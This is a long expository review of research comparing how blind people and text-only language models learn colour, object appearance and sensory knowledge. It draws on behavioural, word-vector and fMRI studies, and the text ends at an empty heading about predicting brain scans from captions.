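In 1978 Gloria Marmor, then at Princeton, tested 48 students, some blind from early life, some blind from later in life and some sighted. Each ranked 36 pairs of colour words, such as green and gold, by how similar the two colours were. Marmor turned the rankings into colour wheels, which were very similar across the three groups, according to The American Scholar. The early-blind students tended to swap gold with yellow and purple with violet, and their answers varied more.

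Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper found less agreement in 1992, in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*. Their participants ranked all pairs of nine hue names by similarity. Shepard and Cooper then used multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the distances match the rankings as closely as possible. When participants had only the names, everyone with any colour vision produced the colour circle, in which red runs through orange, yellow, green and blue back to red. When they saw the colours themselves, the colour-blind participants' circle collapsed along the red–green direction, so they had evidently learned the full circle from language. The totally blind participants all fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision, though some overlapped with the colour-blind.

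Saysani and colleagues reached a more favourable result in 2018. The University of Auckland thesis *How the Blind “See” Colour* describes similar experiments, in which the maps of people born blind and of people who had lost their sight later both approximated the colour circle, for basic colour words and for more descriptive ones. The thesis also covers people with severe red–green colour blindness. Their map lost a dimension when they judged plain colour cards, but regained it when the colours' names were printed on the cards.

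These results conflict less than they seem to. If blind people make different mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel in a group's map, so the map can be a good circle even if few individuals would produce one. Shepard and Cooper used a harder test, comparing individuals with the normal range. Nine hue names also require only a coarse arrangement.

### What animals look like

A larger set of tasks shows the limits of blind people's knowledge of appearance. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people of similar age and education, with another 35 sighted people as a comparison group. Participants worked from animals' names, in Braille or in print. In one task they sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The researchers calculated how often each group put each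 pair of animals in the same pile and correlated these frequencies between the two groups. They also measured how easily sighted people could describe their piles, using an index that rises when people use few words and agree on them.

| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between blind and sighted groups | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| How easily sighted people described their piles | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
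| Correlation with evolutionary distance, sighted group | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with evolutionary distance, blind group | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about colour. If they learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed most about colour, because it is the easiest thing to describe. Sighted participants put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile and pigs and flamingos in a pink one, but the blind group's sorting showed no such piles. Every blind participant's answers about colour could be distinguished from those of the sighted group.

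Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can work out that they have feathers. The mistakes fit this account. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 30% said the same of elephants. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, and 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. The blind group did better on one question, with 55% saying correctly that sharks have scales. Most sighted people said skin, because the scales are too fine to see easily. This kind of inference fails for colour because you can't tell much about an animal's colour from what kind of animal it is. Polar bears, swans and sheep, for example, are all white.

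Kim and colleagues accept that their data cannot fully rule out an explanation closer to Locke's, in which blind people know from touch what "round" means but connect "white" only to other words. Animals are also an unfavourable case, because *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a 2025 study that also covered objects people can and cannot handle, found that blind and sighted people's concepts differed most for animals.

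Knowing the colours of particular objects is also different from understanding colour. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a later experiment by Kim's group with 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow, but they reasoned about colour as the sighted participants did. For example, both groups expected two bananas to match in colour more often than two cars.

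### The dispute over word statistics

Blind people may not need to infer so much. In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (2019), Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan responded to the animal study by running similar tests on word vectors, which a simple algorithm learns by predicting which words occur near one another. Distances between the vectors for animals' names correlated with how both blind and sighted people sorted the animals by shape, texture and colour. Checking whether "shark", for example, was closer to "skin" or to "feathers" also identified an animal's skin covering at well above chance. The vectors contained much less information about animals' colours than about their shapes. For verbs such as "twinkle" and "flare", similarities between the vectors correlated at 0.59 with sighted people's judgements and at 0.63 with blind people's, while the two groups' judgements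 correlated with each other at 0.90.

In *Reply to Lewis et al*, Kim, Elli and Bedny agreed that language is probably a key source of this knowledge, but disagreed that people acquire it by tracking which words occur in similar contexts. On every dimension, blind and sighted people's judgements were more similar to each other than to those derived from word vectors. The vectors also wrongly implied that goldfish have feathers, a mistake no person made. *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* (Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019) also rejected the idea that word statistics teach blind people the typical colours of animals.

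The comparison is weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable than these word vectors. The two explanations also overlap, since Lewis and colleagues showed that word statistics contain much of the animals' taxonomy, and Kim and colleagues think blind people reason from taxonomy. Separate evidence suggests that word statistics matter more to blind people than to sighted people. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* re-analysed an experiment in which people decided whether strings of letters were words. When a word had many close neighbours in a model of word use, blind participants' responses sped up more than those of sighted participants. However, the experiment tested how people recognise words, not what they know about colour.

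### Two places for colour knowledge in the brain

Two people can both know that a rose is red but store that knowledge differently. In 2020 Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues used fMRI to compare how the brains of blind and sighted people represent the colours of familiar objects. In sighted people, the similarity of the objects' colours matched patterns of activity in visual cortex. The review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that in blind people it instead matched activity in language regions of the upper temporal lobe. Wang and colleagues found that one of these regions, towards the front of the left temporal lobe, held colour knowledge in both groups. They concluded that the brain has two forms of such knowledge, one from the senses and one from language and reasoning.

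*Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* points to much the same region. It compared concepts that blind people can perceive with ones they cannot, such as "rainbow", and concluded that the upper outer part of the anterior temporal lobe represents knowledge that does not depend on the senses.

The two forms are connected. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* reports that, in sighted people, knowledge of objects' colours in the visual cortex requires a connection with the language system. The visual cortex of people born blind also responds to language. A match between a language model and visual cortex therefore does not by itself show that the model has captured something visual.

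### Colour words in sentences

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) was the first careful test of text-only models on colour. It compared the models' representations of colour words with the colour space CIELAB, which has one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Distances in CIELAB approximate how different two colours look. In an existing dataset, 51 people had named each of 330 colour chips, so the researchers could place a word such as "maroon" at the average position of the chips that people called maroon. They kept the 18 most common words.

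They then put each word into 366 plain sentences of the form "the skirt is red" and averaged the resulting embeddings. The main models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, were trained only on text. They used RSA with a version of Kendall's rank correlation, which usually gives lower figures than Spearman's. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 and ELECTRA's scored 0.23. The correlation was no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours' positions, and smaller versions of BERT scored lower.

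These scores are modest, and little of the match requires a language model. Simple counts of which words occurred within three words of each colour word reached 0.17, and word vectors reached 0.23. A second analysis, which used regression to predict a chip's CIELAB position from embeddings, gave much higher scores, about 0.75 for the language models and 0.70 to 0.72 for the simple baselines. But each chip's input was an average of the embeddings of its names, weighted by how many people had chosen each name. Neighbouring chips get similar mixtures of names, so people's naming choices provided much of the information about the colour space, whichever embeddings were used. That probably explains why the scores are so close.

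Warm colours fitted better than cool ones. Words common in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", fitted worse, and words that modify many different nouns fitted better. How often a colour word occurred in statements such as "the banana is yellow" made no detectable difference, which resembles the finding that blind people do not learn mainly from explicit descriptions. In a preliminary test, VisualBERT and VideoBERT, which were trained on images or video as well as text, did about as well as the text-only models.

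### Colours as codes, and five other kinds of sensation

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could connect its colour words to something outside ordinary prose. They gave GPT-3, a text-only model from OpenAI, a list of colour names with their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue as three numbers. GPT-3 then had to name the colours for other codes, including some whose names were not in the list. Because GPT-3 might have been repeating memorised codes, they also rotated the colour space, which gave every name a new code but kept neighbouring colours next to each other. As a further control, they assigned the codes at random. The largest model did much better with the rotated codes than with the random ones, so it was using the relations between colours.

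In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, musical notes, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and instrument sounds. Each prompt included three example pairs with their human ratings. The researchers averaged ten answers per pair and correlated the averages with human data.

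| Domain | How the prompt described the items | Best correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Frequencies in hertz | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Colour | Hex codes | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | Decibels | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Consonants | Phonetic symbols | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | Words such as "quinine" | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Instrument sounds | Names of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The older human results could have been in a model's training text, but the data for pitch and consonants were new. GPT-4 matched the human average on both about as well as one half of the human data matched the other (0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants). Western listeners find notes an octave apart especially similar, and GPT-4's similarity ratings also jumped at that interval.

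Of the three models, only GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text. Its lead over the average of the other two was 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch and 0.16 for taste. If the images had caused this lead, it should have been larger for colour than for taste, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute it to more and better text. But the three models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of images.

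*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) asked models to rate how strongly words involve each of the senses. Larger GPT models came closer to human ratings, but every model was further from people than people were from one another. GPT-4 came closer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on images and sound. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues gave a similar task to 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers, who rated words for six senses. They found no difference in how strongly the two groups associated the words with vision.

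Correlations assume that the researcher already knows which colour in the model's table corresponds to which colour in the human one. Kawakita and colleagues dropped that assumption in a study of 93 colours. Let D be the table of human dissimilarities and D′ the model's, and let Γ_ik be the weight with which the method matches human colour i to model colour k. The method looks for the matching that minimises

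Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

where the sum runs over all pairs i, j in one table and all pairs k, l in the other. It succeeds if it pairs each colour with itself without having seen any labels. Evenly spaced hues could be matched equally well in many ways, so success requires the two tables to share the irregularities of colour space as well as its circular shape. The colours of people with typical colour vision matched GPT-4's remarkably well, and GPT-3.5's less well.

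### Could the models have calculated the answers?

In the table of six domains, correlations are near 0.9 for the three with numbers in the prompt and below 0.6 for the three without. Part of the gap comes from noise in the human data, at least for consonants. But the gap is also consistent with the objection that a model given numbers can compare them by arithmetic. The loudness data cover eight tones between 71.1 and 74.6 decibels, and the difference in decibels between two tones is a good estimate of how different they sound.

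A hex code writes the amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255, in base 16. The code #ff5700 therefore means 255, 87 and 0, and one can compute the straight-line distance between two codes. For the three example pairs that Marjieh and colleagues put in every colour prompt, it works out like this:

| Example pair | Distance between the codes | Human similarity rating |
|---|---|---|
| #ff5700 and #ff9b00 | 68 | 0.76 |
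| #b3ff00 and #00ff61 | 204 | 0.45 |
| #FF0000 and #00b2ff | 402 | 0.02 |

A straight line through the top and bottom rows predicts 0.46 for the middle one, so the examples alone suggest a rule that needs no knowledge of how colours look. Three pairs can't show that the rule would work for all 91 in the dataset, and there is no evidence here that GPT-4 used it. Still, the high correlation for colour is only weak evidence that the model had learned from people's descriptions how colours relate.

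The objection still applies to matching without labels, because the prompts in the study of 93 colours also gave the colours as codes. It applies less to the rotated worlds. A published table that lists the code for crimson doesn't help when crimson has a new code, unless the model also works out the rotation. GPT-3 could still compare the new codes numerically, but to use a name that the prompt had not listed, it also needed information about where that name belongs among the others. The octave effect also avoids part of the objection, because a simple difference in hertz would not produce it. But music textbooks describe the effect, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves when the researchers asked for explanations.

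The designs that avoid this problem use only words: the sentences of Abdou and colleagues, the word vectors of Lewis and colleagues, and the taste and instrument prompts of Marjieh and colleagues. Their scores are lower but still above chance. However, the training text may have included web pages that list colour names beside their codes, and the researchers did not remove such pages. A model that learned from these pages would still have learned about colour from text, but its success would not show that ordinary talk of lemons and sunsets carries the same information, because a colour code is a written measurement.

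### Middle layers and many languages

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, studied the layers inside four text-only models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, rather than the models' answers. They used short prompts that contained a hex code, a frequency, a taste or an emotion, took the embedding of the last token at every layer, and compared the distances between embeddings with human data. The colours had little order in the first layers, formed a clear circle in the early-middle ones, and lost it towards the end. Pitch followed a similar course. The structure for taste peaked early and faded quickly, and its fit to individual pairs was noisy. The arrangement of emotions lasted better into the late layers.

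A few months later, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) found weaker evidence using worded descriptions of colours. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* tested five text-only models and one vision-language model, PaliGemma2, on 8,521 descriptions such as "dark green" in ten languages and 21,364 more fanciful ones, such as "garden's darkest night", in six. It used centred kernel alignment, which compares two tables of similarities and gives 1 if they are identical and a value near 0 if they are unrelated. The fit to CIELAB stayed between 0 and about 0.2. On the worded descriptions it peaked in the first few layers and had dropped by about 80% at the last one. The models' representations matched much better across languages, at 0.56 to 0.71 in the initial embeddings and 0.29 to 0.56 in the last layer. PaliGemma2 had the lowest agreement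 at the start, so training on images gave it no advantage there.

The two studies are compatible, because models' colour arrangements can agree across languages without matching what people see. Suppose both English and Spanish writers often mention red and green together, because of traffic lights and Christmas. A model might then place red close to green in both languages, and the two arrangements would match each other but not human vision. Some of the agreement may not concern meaning. Loyola and colleagues attribute part of it to pieces of words that languages share, and their Portuguese descriptions include the English word "navy".

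The choice of colours also affects the fit. Singh and Chopra used a small set of pure hues, which a rough circle fits well. Loyola and colleagues used thousands of descriptions that differ in lightness, strength and wording. When they kept only English descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", the peak fit rose to between 0.31 and 0.41, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for the rest.

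The best layers probably differ because the prompts do. A model has to work out a colour from the digits of a hex code, so a colour circle can appear only after several layers of computation. But the word "red" is already close to related words in the initial embeddings. When Loyola and colleagues repeated their test on small samples, three of the five text-only models fitted CIELAB best in those embeddings.

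Both studies found that the colour arrangement weakens near the output. The last layers prepare a prediction of the next token, and after "the description of the color given as" and a code, the likely next token depends on grammar and phrasing as well as on the colour. A model can still use the arrangement from its middle layers to choose an answer. Loyola and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell warm colours from cool ones. For one model, accuracy reached 96.7% at the sixth layer, where chance was 50%, and fell in later layers. They argue that a layer's fit to CIELAB predicts how well it serves such tasks. The evidence is weaker than their headline correlation of 0.70 suggests, since only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they computed were statistically significant, and their average size was 0.38. A layer can evidently separate warm colours from cool ones without reproducing the distances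 people see between colours.

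## How closely text-only models match human judgements of everyday objects

Knowing that a lemon is a citrus fruit tells you a good deal about it, such as that it is edible and harmless, but not its colour, since limes are citrus fruits too. Text-only models might therefore do better on everyday objects in general than on colours, and researchers have tested this on thousands of objects and words.

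### Size and danger in word vectors

The distance between two word vectors is a single measure of how alike two things are, but people can compare the same things in several respects. Dolphins and alligators, for example, are similar in size but not in how dangerous they are. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, showed that word vectors contain separate scales for such features. They subtracted each of the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of those for "large", "big" and "huge", then averaged the nine differences to get a direction that represents size. The dot product of an animal's vector with this direction estimates the animal's size.

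Grand and colleagues ran 52 tests, each pairing a category, such as animals or cities, with one of 17 features, such as size, danger or cost. They had 25 people rate the items in each test. The median correlation between these ratings and the estimates from the word vectors was 0.47. Correlations ranged from 0.94 for how male or female first names are to −0.15 for how expensive cities are. When the researchers used only one end of each scale, such as the words for "big", the median fell to 0.06. So simply comparing "whale" with "big" would have missed information about size that the vectors contained. None of the 17 features was a colour, a texture or a shape.

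### Concepts inferred from definitions

A word vector also mixes a word's meanings, so "bat" has one vector for both the animal and the club. Ningyu Xu, Qi Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, avoided this by giving a model definitions instead of words. The model had to work as a reverse dictionary, supplying the word that fits a description. Each prompt gave some examples, each with a description, an arrow and the right word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. For "Earth's natural satellite", the answer is "moon".

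The main model was Llama-3-70B, a text-only model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had trained only to predict the next token. The descriptions came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects with definitions and photographs. Llama gave the right word for about 80% of the descriptions when shown one worked example, and about 89% when shown 24. It still got 78% right when the researchers shuffled the words in each description, so the individual words supplied most of the clues.

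To compare the model with people, Xu and colleagues used the embedding at the final arrow, just before the model produces its answer. These embeddings were arranged in much the same way whichever examples came before them. The researchers compared them with two older kinds of vector. FastText vectors are based on the contexts in which words occur, and sense vectors combine this information with WordNet, a dictionary database that lists each meaning of a word separately.

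| Test | Llama-3-70B | Sense vectors | FastText | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with similarity ratings (SimLex-999) | 0.776 | 0.513 | 0.464 | not given |
| Odd-one-out choices on THINGS | 52.4% | 49.7% | 43.5% | 67.7% |
| Sorting objects into 23 categories | 90.6% | 85.1% | 77.9% | not given |

SimLex-999 contains people's ratings of how similar the words in each of 999 pairs are, rather than how strongly people associate them. Lemon and tea, for instance, are associated but not similar. Word vectors tend to score associated words as similar, and Llama's large lead shows that it does this much less.

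Llama's lead is smaller on the odd-one-out task. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy, and people disagree enough that no model could exceed about 67.7%. Llama covered 56% of that range, against 48% for the sense vectors and 30% for FastText. Part of its advantage over FastText may come from the input, because Llama had a definition of each object and FastText had only its name. A definition can also describe appearance, as in one of the paper's examples for the moon, "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky".

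Xu and colleagues also repeated Grand and colleagues' 52 tests. Llama's median correlation with people's ratings was 0.817, although the two studies used different correlation coefficients. Llama's prompts included the two most extreme items in each category, but leaving those items out of the scoring lowered the median only to 0.795.

### Colour is the largest gap

To find out why Llama missed so many human choices, Xu and colleagues needed to know what people had based them on. The psychologist Martin Hebart and colleagues had already described each THINGS object by 66 numbers, one for each dimension, fitted to 4.1 million human odd-one-out choices. None of the numbers is negative and most are near zero, so people can usually name what a dimension represents. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists names including "animal-related", "food-related", "red"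 and "circular or round".

If x is an object's list of numbers, this kind of model predicts that people will treat i and j as the closest pair among i, j and k with probability

exp(x_i · x_j) / (exp(x_i · x_j) + exp(x_i · x_k) + exp(x_j · x_k))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that lemon, banana and plum each score 1 on "food-related", and that lemon and banana also score 1 on "yellow". The dot product is 2 for lemon and banana and 1 for each of the other two pairs. The formula then gives a 58% probability that people will pick the plum as the odd one out. Without the "yellow" dimension, the probability drops to 33%, so this choice depends mainly on yellow.

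Xu and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time in this way to find the most important one for each human choice. Llama failed most often when that dimension was a colour. Yellow, green, black, red, orange, sand-coloured and white had the seven highest failure rates, followed by texture and then shape. Xu and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict each of the 66 numbers from Llama's embeddings. It predicted categories such as animals and food well, and colours worst. A regression can use information that has little effect on overall distances, so the problem isn't only that Llama gives colour too little weight.

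Two features of the design probably make the gap look larger than it is. The regression generally did worse on dimensions that matter less to people's choices overall, and colours rank fairly low, with white 22nd, red 24th and orange 59th. More importantly, people saw photographs, while Llama read definitions. People can group a red balloon in a photograph with other red things, but no definition of "balloon" would reveal the colour. A sighted person who had only the definitions would also fail to predict some of those choices. Linhardt and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to replace the THINGS photographs with captions, in which the results changed significantly with the captioning method.

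Still, when people born blind judge animals, colour, texture and shape have the same order of difficulty. Xu and colleagues make the same comparison and suggest that such information may be hard to learn from language or missing from it.

They found a similar division in the brain. Three people had looked at photographs of 720 of the objects in a scanner, and Xu and colleagues averaged each voxel's responses to the photographs of the same object. An encoding model based on Llama's embeddings predicted activity in many parts of the visual cortex, especially the areas that respond most to faces, bodies and places. To see how much of this the 66 human dimensions could also explain, they fitted both together and subtracted:

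variance only Llama explains = R²(both) − R²(human dimensions alone)

The same subtraction with the roles reversed gives the variance that only the human dimensions explain. The human dimensions and Llama's embeddings shared much of the explained variance, mainly in high-level visual cortex, where Llama's embeddings added a modest amount of their own. The human dimensions added more in the early visual areas, which respond to simple features such as edges. So people's choices contained information about how objects look that Llama's embeddings lacked.

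### Dimensions derived from a model's own choices

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied Hebart's method to language models. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from the models about the same 1,854 objects and used these choices to fit 66 numbers for each object. According to Ramidi and Scharp, they compared ChatGPT-3.5, which takes only text, with Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images.

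Du and colleagues could interpret the dimensions of both models' embeddings, which included categories such as "animal-related" and visual properties such as "fine-grained pattern". Both sets of embeddings also aligned with activity in brain areas that respond to bodies, faces and places. The paper's title mentions only multimodal models, but the ChatGPT-3.5 results are the relevant ones for learning from text alone. Xinhua (2025), the Chinese state news agency, reported that the multimodal models agreed more with people's choices. Images may not be the reason, because the two models came from different companies and differed in many other ways.

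A dimension with a human-like name may not rank objects as people do. "Fine-grained pattern" was one of the human dimensions that Xu and colleagues predicted poorly from Llama's embeddings. Du and colleagues also derived their dimensions from a model's answers, whereas Llama's embeddings are internal states, and a model's answers and internal states can differ considerably.

### Ratings of the senses

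Qihui Xu, Yingying Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared models with two large collections of human ratings, using about 4,442 words that appear in both. The Glasgow Norms cover features that Xu and colleagues call non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word is. For the Lancaster Norms, people rated how strongly they experience a word's meaning through six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions of five parts of the body. For example, they rated how much they experience "flower" by smelling.

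The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained on text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images. At first the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. They then checked whether a model's ratings agreed with one person's as closely as two people's ratings agreed with each other. The table gives the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread. A positive number means people agreed better with one another than with the model.

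| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Ease of imagining | 1.60 | −0.71 | 2.14 | 0.61 |
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Actions of the hand and arm | 1.16 | −0.40 | 2.19 | 1.85 |

Across all four models, 16 of 28 comparisons for non-sensorimotor features showed no clear sign that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions, and all six of those were GPT-4's.

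Xu and colleagues also used RSA to compare how models and people arranged the words within each group of features. The match fell from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor features, but the pattern differed between models. For the OpenAI models, the correlation was 0.01 to 0.03 lower for sensory features than for non-sensorimotor ones, and about 0.2 lower for motor features. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both, and no lower for motor features than for sensory ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may describe movements less often than sights and sounds, or that learning about movement may depend more on having a body.

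### Did training on images make the difference?

Training on images is an obvious explanation for why GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on sight. Xu and colleagues tested this by calculating how closely human ratings for each feature correlated with human ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. If images caused the improvement, the models should have improved more on features closer to sight. Correlation with sight accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

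The comparison remains a weak test of whether images help. GPT-4 was a later model than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had not disclosed how the two differed in size, training text and further training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore couldn't isolate the effect of images. Their figures also don't fit well with the idea that images made the difference. In the table, GPT-4's d is 1.91 lower than GPT-3.5's for sight, but 2.74 lower for taste, which has almost nothing to do with sight. Gemini, which trained on images, remained far from people on sight. DeepSeek-V3, a later model that takes only text, did about as well as GPT-4, so a model can reach that level without images.

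Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that takes images as well as text. Its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, about what random numbers would give. After they fine-tuned it on human ratings, its RSA score over all the senses and actions rose from 0.19 to 0.72 on English words. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised the score on English words to 0.58. Ratings of about 2,400 words could hardly teach the model what people see, hear and touch, so it probably had much of the relevant information already and learned from the ratings how to use it. If so, a low score in a rating task can understate what a model has learned.

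A better test would compare a language model before and after training on images. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) and *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) both use such pairs. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, came close to this design with two sizes of the Qwen3 model, each with a text-only version and a version trained on images. They asked the models to rate how strongly 751 nouns relate to 14 aspects of experience, such as colour, emotion and movement. The text-only version agreed better with people at both sizes (0.703 to 0.517 for the larger pair and 0.507 to 0.457 for the smaller). This shows that adding images doesn't reliably make a model's ratings more like people's, but not that images do harm, since the versions may also differ in other parts of their training.

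### Why the conclusions differ

Ningyu Xu's group concluded that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting text, while Qihui Xu's group concluded that models without grounding do not recover sensorimotor features. Both conclusions can be right because the groups measured different things.

Sensory ratings measure how much a word has to do with sight, not what the thing looks like. A model could correctly rate "lemon" as highly visual but describe lemons as blue. It could also know that lemons are yellow but use the rating scale differently from people. So neither a poor match nor a good match on these ratings is evidence of whether a model knows what things look like.

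The odd-one-out task gives more information about how objects are arranged, but many of its questions are easy to answer without visual knowledge. Given a lemon, a banana and a hammer, a model only needs to know which two are fruit. Given a lemon, a banana and a plum, it needs to know their colours, and Llama was wrong most often on choices that depended on colour. An average over all the questions hides this. Llama can fairly be called human-like in how it groups objects into kinds, but not in how it groups them by appearance.

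Word-triplet tasks can be even coarser. In Linhardt and colleagues' task, the one with "cat", "rat" and "meow", a method based only on the Lancaster ratings agreed with the majority of people 74% of the time. Those ratings measure how much a word involves each sense and part of the body, but not which colours, shapes or movements. The average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time, so the task leaves little room to detect knowledge of appearance.

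Larger, later text-only models match people's sensory ratings much better than GPT-3.5 did. In Chlapanis and colleagues' rating experiment, Llama 3.1's correlation with people on the sensory features was −0.16 with 8 billion parameters and 0.73 with 70 billion, and the larger text-only Qwen3 model reached 0.81. The claim that text-only models do not recover sensory features is therefore out of date for ratings like these. The match was weaker for movement, where the same two larger models scored 0.50 and 0.38, and bigger models were not consistently better.

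Recognising that a word involves the senses is also different from thinking of the senses unprompted. Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models, including some of the strongest of early 2026, to list the properties that came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", and sorted the answers into types such as sensory and emotional. The models listed more word associations and fewer emotions and inner states than people do. Their best correlation with people was 0.38, against a ceiling of about 0.97, whereas the best model had reached 0.76 against a ceiling of 0.87 when asked for ratings. A second experiment included concrete words, on which the models came closer to people, but their correlations reached only 0.36 to 0.53 against a ceiling of 0.92.

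Lack of sensory experience may not be the only cause. Chlapanis and colleagues also tested versions of two models from before their developers trained them to follow instructions. Both listed more emotions and inner states than the instruction-trained versions and matched people better (0.41 against 0.37 for one model and 0.45 against 0.36 for the other). Training a model to be a helpful assistant may therefore make its associations less like a person's, even though it doesn't change the model's sensory experience.

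## Image captions turned into vectors predict activity in visual cortex

People give ratings and odd-one-out choices deliberately, and they can do so by thinking about what a thing is without recalling how it looks. A brain scan made while someone looks at a photograph records a response that does not depend on such a judgement. If embeddings from a text-only model predict this response in the visual cortex, the structure the model learned from text has something in common with how people process what they see.

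### From word counts to sentences

The first predictions of this kind used word counts. Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, scanned nine people while they looked at 60 nouns with pictures, from 12 categories such as tools and vegetables. They described each noun by 25 numbers, one for each of 25 verbs such as "eat", "push" and "see", reflecting how often the noun occurs near that verb in a trillion words of text. "Celery" scored 0.84 for "eat". They then used an early form of encoding model, which predicted each voxel's activity as a weighted sum of these numbers.

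Mitchell and colleagues fitted the weights on 58 nouns, then predicted the scans for the other two. The predictions matched each noun to its own scan 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 62% when both nouns came from the same category, as celery and corn do. When the researchers replaced the verbs with sets of 25 randomly chosen words, accuracy averaged 60%, and the best of 115 sets reached 68%. Participants saw a word and a picture together, so the experiment could not separate the effects of reading from those of seeing.

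*Semantic vector space models predict neural responses to complex visual stimuli* (2015) used the embeddings of words that describe a natural scene to predict responses in later visual areas. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, studied language instead, using brain recordings of 102 people reading Dutch sentences. The better a language model predicted words, the better its embeddings generally predicted brain activity, although the very best word predictors did slightly worse than some weaker ones. Even networks with random parameters had an average correlation of 0.019 with the fMRI signal, against 0.048 for a trained one, which is another reason to treat a score above zero as weak evidence.

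### The Natural Scenes Dataset

Most of the later work on pictures uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, which Emily Allen and colleagues published in 2022. Eight people each spent 30 to 40 sessions in a 7-tesla scanner, which has a much stronger magnet than the usual 3-tesla machine. *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* gives the participants' ages as 19 to 32. The scans had voxels 1.8 millimetres across. Each person saw 9,000 to 10,000 colour photographs of everyday scenes, for three seconds at a time, and reported whether each had appeared before. The plan was to show every photograph three times, but some participants did not finish.

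The researchers planned to show all eight people the same 1,000 photographs and to vary the rest from person to person, for about 73,000 in all. In the end, all eight saw 906 of the shared photographs at least once and 515 the full three times. Researchers often keep those 515 for testing.

The photographs come from Common Objects in Context (COCO), a Microsoft collection in which each picture has captions from five online workers, each a sentence of about 11 words. A text-only model receives only the captions, while the brain responses come from people who saw the photographs but never the captions.

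### Predicting the scans from captions

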